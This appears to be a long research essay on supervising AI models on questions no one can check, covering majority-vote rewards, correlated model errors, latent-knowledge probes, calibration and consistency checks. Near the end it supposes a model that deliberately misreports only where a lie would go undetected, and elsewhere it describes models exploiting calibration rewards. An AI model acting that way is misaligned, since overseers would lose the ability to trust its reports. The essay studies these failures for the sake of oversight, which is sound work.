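The experiment on 32 misjudged problems is the most striking case of errors doing little harm, because accuracy on other problems rose even though nearly every vote was wrong. He and colleagues chose the problems by a vote over 64 samples but trained on votes over eight, so a few early steps had one or two correct votes by chance.

They also ran a smaller version with a confidence reward. They took six MATH problems on which the highest-scoring solution was nearly always wrong and trained on each one separately for 100 passes. They then checked two other problems that the model had originally answered incorrectly, and its answers to both had become correct.

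But those two test problems were not typical. They were the two that had gone from wrong to right in the experiment on 25 single problems, and the model already scored their correct solutions highly. Training on other problems made the model more decisive in general, which helps where it already favours the right answer. It would presumably hurt where the model favours a wrong one, but this experiment had no such test problems.

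Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the answers. In the label-trained run by Wilson and colleagues, the share of solutions with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Any reward that requires a readable answer teaches this, whether or not the answer is right. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, and all the experiments on wrong answers used Qwen models. A lesson such as "finish the solution and state the answer" applies to every problem, so it builds up while the wrong answers cancel, though a model needs to learn it only once.

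### Different models, same mistakes

A supervisor could also try to cancel errors by asking several models instead of one and taking a vote, but the vote can't correct a mistake that the models share. If no model has read a recent court ruling, they may all give the same wrong answer about it. That mistake has no effect on their answers to other questions, so it differs from a mistake that one model repeats across questions, which misdirects its training.

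Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

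Agreement between accurate models is partly inevitable, because they both give the right answer so often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they answered independently. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Similarity rises with capability, so the models that a supervisor would most want to use as checks on one another are also the most alike. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves,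 after controlling for accuracy.

Extra estimates add little information when they are strongly correlated. If the average correlation between N estimates is ρ, they contain as much information as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to Fermi estimation (rough numerical guesses from general knowledge). Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them contained as much information as about 1.65 independent ones. For 30 estimates from one model, the equivalent was typically between 1.1 and 1.3. Similar training text could produce this correlation, but so could badly written questions or mistakes in the answer key.

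A benchmark of Colombian law shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions checked by legal experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

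The average model scored about 75%, and the majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a supervisor who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore a bit too strong. But the vote fell far short of the about 98% that 15 models with that average accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. The hardest questions show where shared errors come from. Some asked about a document that the models had not received or a ruling that came after their training. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right option, and one contained a mistake.

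### When a panel of models helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, and their agreement decided which of 12 candidate solutions from one of them, Qwen3-235B, to accept. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the panel picked a correct solution for all 17 that had one among the candidates. A majority vote among the 12 candidates was right on 11.

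Liu uses three measurements to explain when to expect this: the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often a mistaken model gives the same tempting wrong answer as the others. Suppose four models are each right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.4% of questions. If the correlation is 0.5, close to what Liu measured, all four will be wrong on 9.5%. At that correlation, if a mistaken model picks the tempting answer half the time, all four will pick it on only 0.6% of questions, because their wrong answers scatter. If a mistaken model picks it 90% of the time, all four will pick it on 6.2%.

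The right answer can win a vote even when most models are wrong, if their errors are scattered. If 30% of the models give the right answer and the others split evenly among seven wrong ones, the right answer has three times as many votes as any other. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong. Errors are less scattered on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, and when all the models learned the same misconception from the same textbooks.

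Liu's results vary by subject in the way this predicts:

| Questions | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 53% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option general knowledge) | 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On GPQA, the panel was unanimously wrong on six questions, though two of these turned out to be grading mistakes. On one of the other four, all the models gave an enthalpy per mole, which is the usual convention, but the answer key gave it per gram. Counting votes cannot expose an error like this, however many there are, because every model follows the same convention.

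The panel's members should also be about equally strong, since Liu found that a vote does not beat the best member when their strengths are very unequal. Using models from different developers may help less than people expect, because most of the benefit seems to come from using different models at all. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

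A panel of models can also supply the reward for training. Liu fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions that matched the consensus of three other models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 when it trained on its own majority answers and 5.5 with true labels. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.5 points from the panel, 9.0 from its own majority answers and 10.5 from true labels. Each figure comes from one run of a single round of fine-tuning, a much easier test than the long training runs that collapse. Tan and colleagues trained several models together on their combined rewards. The result was 3.6% worse than training on true labels and 13.6% better than the best method in which one model rewarded itself. The other models' answers are outside evidence for the model in training, so these gains do not conflict with the argument from information.

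### Which errors to expect beyond human competence

Almost all the evidence that a model's errors cancel comes from maths. A long calculation can go wrong in many places, and an algebra slip on one problem has little to do with a miscounted case on another. Correct solutions share careful method, which tends to add up across a training batch. Errors may well cancel in the same way on other hard questions that depend on reasoning from stated premises, even when no person can follow the reasoning.

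The outlook is worse for questions that depend on facts about the world. All the models may lack the same fact or have learned the same outdated view, and the evidence that better models share more mistakes suggests that improving the models won't be enough to fix this. A single model may also apply one mistaken principle to thousands of questions, for example by judging every research plan by how closely it resembles published work. Training on the model's votes would then push the model in the same direction every time, as the length rule did. Wilson and colleagues expect true labels to matter most where misconceptions are widespread.

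The useful signal is also weaker on harder problems, so even unrelated errors take more problems to cancel. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between label gradients (ρ) was 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. By the rule that the signal outweighs the noise after about 1/ρ problems, this would take about 45 problems of the first kind and 150 of the second.

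Wilson and colleagues' method could settle much of this, because it measures the alignment of errors directly. They needed about 150 to 640 problems per model. Someone could repeat the measurement in law, medicine or experimental science, using questions with expert labels and sorting them by how often the model gets them right. If errors become more aligned as the model's success rate falls, a supervisor should expect the same or worse on questions beyond the experts' competence. Continuing the measurement past step 20 and into collapse would also help. If errors become more aligned before accuracy falls, that would point to shared errors as the cause of the collapse.

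Neither test can be used on questions that nobody can grade. A lab could get closer by using questions whose answers will arrive later, such as the outcomes of clinical trials still running. The gradients depend only on the model and its solutions, so the lab could save both today and calculate the errors when the results arrive. Without any labels, it can still check whether votes on two halves of a batch push the model in the same direction, but a reward for short solutions would easily pass that check because it pushes the same way on every problem.

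## Whether confidence tracks truth on questions no one can check

All three views of self-rewarded training depend on how often a model's preferred answer is right. Researchers have measured this only on questions with known answers, so anyone supervising a model on questions beyond human competence has to assume that the result holds there too.

Confidence may not track truth on questions no one can check, even if it does on questions with known answers, because the latter are not a random sample. People have already solved them, and the text that models learn from often includes those solutions or similar ones. The true answer to these questions is also nearly always the one informed people believe, so we can't tell from a good score whether the model prefers what is true or what informed people believe.

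Drawing more samples doesn't correct a model's bias. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the errors of a majority vote into bad luck in sampling and bias in the model. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 60% of its solutions, the chance that a vote over m samples goes wrong is at most e^(−2m × 0.1²), where 0.1 is the distance between 60% and an even split. That limit is 54% for 31 samples and 0.6% for 255. If the model gives the right answer in only 40% of its solutions, the same formula limits the chance that the vote goes right. More samples then make the wrong answer win more reliably, and the vote looks as decisive as a correct one. Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

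### What a person would believe

The worry that a signal might follow human belief instead of truth is older than self-rewarded training. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), illustrates it with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the security cameras will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the cameras went on showing it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to take the theft into account, so in some sense it has information about the theft that people watching the video lack.

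Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the prediction model's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* would put the model's internal information about the diamond into human terms, while a *human simulator* would give the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and the training examples leave those cases out.

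Human mistakes make this worse. Suppose experts are right about 95% of the yes-or-no questions they feel able to grade and 60% of those they can't settle. On the questions they grade, a reporter that always gives the true answer matches 95% of the experts' labels, while a reporter that always gives the experts' answer matches all of them. On the questions they can't settle, the truthful reporter is right every time and the other is right 60% of the time. Testing or training on the experts' labels would therefore favour the reporter that copies their mistakes.

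One remedy is to compare answers across situations. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only there, and a person might notice the mismatch. But training a reporter to pass such checks may only teach it to give answers that look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false account could always pass. If none could, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people normally need further assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent accounts. They say this argument is far from watertight. If it holds, it also applies to Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for answers that fit together.

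*ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, explains how the same difficulty defeats proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state. A reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible. Its answers then vary as the proposals require but give the supervisor no information about the theft.

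These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues looked for any conceivable world in which a training method fails, and they simplified the model's and the person's reasoning to Bayesian networks. They show that a consistent signal can follow human belief, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does so in real models.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, ran such experiments at Google DeepMind on the probe that Burns and colleagues had fitted without labels. They first proved that the loss can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If a probe gives the "Yes" version of the question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the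 two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The loss is then 0, the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a probe as simple as those in use could represent it.

In the experiments, the probes picked up irrelevant properties. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the consistency probes identified the added word perfectly, and two simpler unsupervised methods also followed the word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

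Their third test had no such cue. A few worked examples showed Alice sorting short texts by topic, correctly except when the text was about a company, when she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies, and on these almost half of the consistency probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The researchers had used labels only from the other topics to decide which of each probe's two outputs meant "true", much as a supervisor who knew the answers to only some questions would. The probes were accurate on those topics, so the labels did not reveal the problem. The simpler unsupervised methods were less sensitive to Alice's opinion, but the activations still grouped partly by it.

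Burns replied to this kind of worry in 2022, arguing that few features in a network would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They also concede that supervised methods have the problem of needing accurate labels, and that it's unclear which problem is harder.

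### Stress tests on Llama

Canavan and colleagues then tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They assumed that the supervisor has a base model, unlabelled examples of the hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier task, which is deciding which of two numbers is larger. They ran most tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and some on the 70-billion-parameter version.

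Some of the researchers' methods change only the prompt. The model answers directly, sees examples with random labels, or sees its own earlier predictions as examples over several rounds. Other methods fit probes to the activations, using the consistency loss, the direction in which paired activations differ most, or the labels from the easy task. The researchers also tried to improve the probes by training on the consistency loss and the easy labels together, and by combining up to 256 probes into one vote. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. The tests were lenient in one respect, because the researchers used true labels to choose which layer to probe and to decide whether a high score from an unsupervised probe meant true or false.

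In the first set of tests, methods had to pick the better of two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, to school maths problems from GSM8K. The researchers added a salient feature to one of the two solutions at random, so it carried no information about correctness. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one solution. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense.

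Two other datasets also had competing features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the combined probes built from the main directions of difference gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except repeated prompting followed toxicity at least about as closely. The supervisor never told the model what mattered in the earlier test with poems about the sun. Here the prompts named the property the supervisor wanted, and most methods still followed a different one at least about as closely.

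A supervisor looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, which is a problem for the unsupervised probes because they subtract the average "Yes" activation. If every claim in the training set is true, that average also contains whatever marks a claim as true, so the subtraction removes it. On GSM8K, the probes did much worse when every training solution was correct than when half were. When every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with the half-correct set. This was unexpected, because the same reasoning predicts trouble there too.

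The next experiment used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmless sequence as safer than a random malicious one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on those examples. That probe scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

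**Unanswerable questions.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be decisive about the maths and noncommittal about the politics. The researchers measured

share = ½V₁ ÷ (½V₁ + ½V₂ + ¼d²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the truth scores for maths and politics and d is the distance between their averages. A method that treats the two alike scores 50%, and one that is decisive only about maths approaches 100%. Every method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores vary two thirds as much as the maths scores.

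A weakness of the measure is that a large d also lowers the share. The consistency probe mostly separated political claims from maths, so its low score does not simply reflect overconfidence. Repeated prompting shows the problem more clearly, because it did well on the maths but also produced confident verdicts on politics.

The combined methods helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably. Laurito and colleagues had proposed in 2024 clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately, but this did little against the professor cue. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. But their tests make it hard to argue that truth stands out by default, since small, ordinary changes to a dataset were enough to make something else stand out instead.

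### Stated confidence on open problems

Farquhar and Canavan used models that are now old or small. For current frontier models, the closest evidence comes from asking them how sure they are. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Open mathematical problems allow a test with no human answer key, because a proof checker can verify the solutions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed 13 that were badly stated or already solved. The model then spent about three weeks on the problems, and the researchers had its solutions checked in Lean, a proof checker.

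| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The stated chances were a very poor forecast of how many problems the model would solve. They add up to about 54, and it solved nine, which is still an impressive result for open conjectures. They were better at ranking the problems. A random solved problem had a higher stated chance than a random unsolved one 71% of the time, although with nine successes the standard error is about 10 points. The 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest.

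Some of the overconfidence follows from the study's design. The model chose problems on which it rated its chances highly, and selecting by an imperfect estimate favors overestimates. It was also predicting whether it could find a proof, whereas a supervisor usually needs to know whether a finished answer is right. Still, the results suggest that confidence can help rank problems even when its values are far off. Someone with a few dozen graded results could learn that a stated confidence of 80% corresponds to a success rate of something like 35%, but that correction depends on outside evidence.

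Calibration can also change with the form of the question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific results and tests six models on results published after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when asked which of four approaches would lead to a result. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 2. When the models were asked whether a result would be achieved at all, their accuracy was close to 50% and the gaps ranged from 16 to 31 points.

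The four-option and yes-or-no questions covered the same discoveries, so good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on the other. Four options also give a model a lot of information, since one of them has to be right. The yes-or-no questions probably weren't unpredictable, because people with the same evidence got 73% right on a sample of 100 results in AI, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. But GPT-4o was the oldest of the six models in the study, and stronger models than any of them have come out since.

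### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on correct answers often makes calibration worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Reasoning accuracy improved, but the measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models predict the next token with well-calibrated probabilities, and that an older method, training on human preferences, considerably degrades them.

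The reward explains much of this. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives an answer and a confidence c. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the value of c, the model loses nothing by claiming certainty. Penalising the gap between c and correctness, with a reward of −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, discourages false certainty but lets the model get the best possible score, 0, by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. If it instead has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 0.5, it gets −0.25.

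Adding 1 to the reward for right answers removes this incentive. A model with probability p of being right then maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence c = p. This reward is p², so the model also gains by being more accurate. In the paper's experiments, models exploited badly designed rewards on some datasets but did not exploit the corrected ones.

Even a sound reward may have little effect on stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B trained on such a reward for 437 steps and kept stating an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. However, these reinforcement learning runs had little tuning, and a different fine-tuning method reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to about 3 points on the same kind of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning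 Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A preliminary round of fine-tuning that spreads out the model's stated confidence improved calibration on 16 benchmarks.

All of these benchmarks have known answers. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) attempts calibration without labels by training the model to state, in each solution, the share of samples that reached the same answer. If five of eight solutions to the counting question end in 53, which is wrong, and two end in 47, which is right, the model learns to state 62.5% confidence in 53 and 25% in 47. This calibrates the model to agreement among its own samples, which is useful only where agreement already tracks truth.

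Asking a model to judge its own answer isn't a dependable way to tell whether the answer is true. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) studied small models after reinforcement learning and found that the probability a model gave to its own answer being true had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### When the answer key is wrong

So far the comparison has been with true answers, but a real supervisor at the edge of expertise has only the answers experts write down. Errors in those answers can make a model look worse than it is. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. On the revised items, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45, where 0 is perfect. Much of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark,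 though a calibration error of 45 is still very large.

Theoretical physics is a clearer case. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, supplied by specialists, with numerical answers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web and a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The one it missed required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

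At first the researchers marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they rechecked these with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one every time. On these problems, where expert belief differed from the truth, Astra's answers followed the truth. Training a model on the original answer key would have penalised correct physics. This is good evidence for the view that supervision should draw out what a strong model knows, at least where a problem has a definite answer that known methods can reach.

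This is weaker evidence about questions that nobody can check. The errors were found because Astra disagreed with the key, so a mistake that Astra and a specialist both made would have counted as a correct answer. The specialists could also recognise their errors once they looked again, so the questions were within human competence even though some of the original labels were wrong. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as applications of known techniques and say that choosing worthwhile questions remains a human job.

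Models still make confident errors in theoretical physics, and some of these errors resemble right answers. On a question about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), strong models sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. Without web access, Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible, and a supervisor with no answer key might well have accepted that verdict.

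### Questions whose answers come later

Researchers could also settle this with questions whose answers arrive only after a model's training ends, if they recorded the model's confidence and the experts' beliefs in advance. The most informative questions are the ones the experts get wrong, because those are the only ones where the truth differs from what the experts believed. If experts are wrong on 10% of 1,000 questions, there are 100 such questions. A signal that matches the truth on 80% of them would be easy to distinguish from one that matches the experts on 80%, since the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

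Wu and colleagues have started a collection of unsettled questions, which they call a Time Capsule. Because the answers aren't known yet, they use it for now to compare models' predictions and confidence. One question, since resolved, was when AI agents would reach 83% on a test of computer use. They did so in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted.

Forecasts are an imperfect test because the future partly depends on chance. A model can be wrong about when something will happen and right about facts that already hold but that nobody has established. Mathematics is a better test in this respect. Khaitan and colleagues used 100 conjectures, 75 of which were still open after their study. They asked the model for its chance of solving each one, and a similar study could easily ask whether each is true. Researchers could then grade the answers against later proofs and counterexamples,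 without relying on expert opinion.

Even so, this would test only questions that people eventually settle. The result would generalize better if researchers grouped the questions by how many experts had answered them correctly before they were settled. If confidence tracked truth equally well as that number fell towards zero, a supervisor would have some reason to expect the same on questions that stay open.

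Deliberate misreporting is a further problem, which Canavan and colleagues say their tests don't address. The human simulator doesn't need any intention to deceive, since training may favour it. A model that did intend to deceive could answer truthfully whenever it expected a false answer to be discovered, and misreport only on the rest. Its record on questions whose answers become known later could then be perfect without showing whether it was truthful on the others.

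## Whether failure can be noticed without knowing the answers

A self-rewarded training run can collapse within a few hundred steps, but answers can take years to arrive. Researchers discover collapse by using held-back answers. Without them, an overseer has only the rising reward and the model's output.

Reading a model's solutions is enough to catch the crudest failures. Anyone who read ten solutions from the model that answered 1 to every problem would have noticed that something was wrong, and a program that tracks average length would detect padded or shrinking solutions. Other failures don't show in the text. In Ding's small network with the balance bonus, the answers split between yes and no as they should, but accuracy on new inputs was about chance. A wrong consensus is even harder to notice, because the model writes sensible solutions that keep ending in the same wrong number, and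 its accuracy on other problems may not fall. Most proposed warning signs can detect collapse but not a stable wrong consensus.

### Answers that can't both be right

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general test. They look for rules that the true answers to related questions must satisfy, ask the model those questions, and search for answers that break the rules. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which one.

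Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2, so at least one is off by 0.1 or more. If the model had given 0.7 and 0.3, it would have passed this check, even if the right probability for the claim was 0.05. The wrong answers to the two counting questions, 53 and 47, also pass because they add up to 100.

Fluri and colleagues needed a system that was already better than people, so they used the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). No person can say what the right score is, but an amateur can see that some positions must have the same score.

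| Rule | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own best move barely changes the score | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

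A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, and checking the first rule alone turned up about 180 positions with a gap that large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after its own recommended move was played. People who would lose every game to Leela had caught it in a blunder, which is among the most encouraging evidence for this kind of oversight.

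The violations become rarer as the system gets stronger, but slowly. Increasing Leela's search eightfold, to 3,200 nodes per position, reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A genetic algorithm designed to find violations found up to nine times as many as random sampling. These checks cannot detect an error that Leela makes consistently across every version of a position.

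The rules are looser outside games. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to grant bail after they added a crime to the defendant's criminal record. Both models are long out of date, so these tests matter mainly because they show that people can write such rules without knowing the answers. It is harder to think of many such rules for judging the merit of a research plan.

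### Putting a price on inconsistency

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how bad a violation is. They treat the model's probabilities as prices and compute the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happens. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

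This is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a failed check, while 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.043. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although their sum is as far from 1 as that of 0.5 and 0.6, because the same error counts for more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

They applied ten rules of this kind to forecasters built from eight models, using questions whose outcomes they could look up. Less consistent forecasters were usually less accurate. The correlation between the trader's profit and the Brier score (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome) was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The best single rule, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, was that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must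 equal the probability of both. The rule about negations had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke it more tended to be slightly more accurate.

Some of this only reflects general ability, since the forecasters' error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Still, an overseer who has several forecasters and doesn't know the outcomes could use consistency to guess which forecaster to trust, though any particular consistent forecast could still be wrong.

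### Training on consistency

Consistency loses much of its value as a test once training rewards it. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its right answers pass a consistency check 95% of the time while its wrong answers pass 50% of the time. An answer that passes then has an 82% chance of being right. If training teaches the model to make its wrong answers pass 95% of the time too, that chance falls to 70%, and passing the check is no longer evidence that an answer is right.

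Paleka and colleagues tried a mild version of this without any training. They took forecasts from GPT-4o mini, generated related questions, and adjusted each forecast to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can pass several of the rules by answering 50% to everything. Calculation shows that this strategy passes seven of the ten. The three it fails include both rules that chain conditional probabilities together, and violations of those two tracked inaccuracy most closely on both sets of questions. If a forecaster can satisfy a rule with such a simple trick, the rule would probably make a poor reward.

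The majority-vote reward is itself a weak consistency check, and a model that always answers 1 passes it perfectly. An overseer would do better to keep other consistency rules out of the reward and use them only for testing. The rule about the two counting questions would expose the model that always answers 1, because 1 and 1 don't add up to 100, but it would not expose the model that answers 53 and 47. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that it expects the model to fail, which would make the rules harder to learn in advance. These checks would still find only contradictions, so they would miss a wrong consensus that is coherent.

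### When the text stops changing

Other proposals monitor the training run instead of the answers. Wang and colleagues, whose system has a model write its own questions and train on its own answers, start from the idea that such a model has little left to learn once its output contains nothing new. After each round, they fine-tune a separate language model with only 160 million parameters on the text from that round. They then measure how hard it is for this small model to predict the text of the next round:

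gain in round t = difficulty of round t's text − difficulty of round t − 1's text

Difficulty is the average negative log probability per token under a small model trained only on round t − 1. Wang and colleagues call the gain "learnable information gain". It is zero if the new round repeats the old one, because the two terms are then equal.

In the main example, a 15-round run of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH problems, the gain reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and then declined through round 15. Four better-known signals (the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's choices and two measures of how varied its text was) only fluctuated and gave no warning of the decline.

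Wang and colleagues then applied a stopping rule to this run and to five published methods. The rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

| Which checkpoint to keep | Average accuracy on MATH | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 39.01% | 15 |
| The one where the information gain says stop | 46.32% | 6.3 |
| The best on held-out questions with known answers, stopping when they show no improvement for two rounds | 47.01% | 7.7 |
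| The best on the test itself, chosen in hindsight | 47.15% | 7.7 |

The label-free rule recovered about 90% of what the unmonitored runs had lost, using about 2% more computation. This is the best result for any warning of this type. However, the main example is a weaker test than it looks, because its rewards came from the true answers, not a vote.

The alarm can also come late. When Wang and colleagues switched a run from maths to programming and left the small model fitted to the maths text, the alarm came at round 8, two rounds after accuracy had peaked. Refitting the small model on the first round of programming moved the alarm to round 5, but this requires someone to notice that the task has changed.

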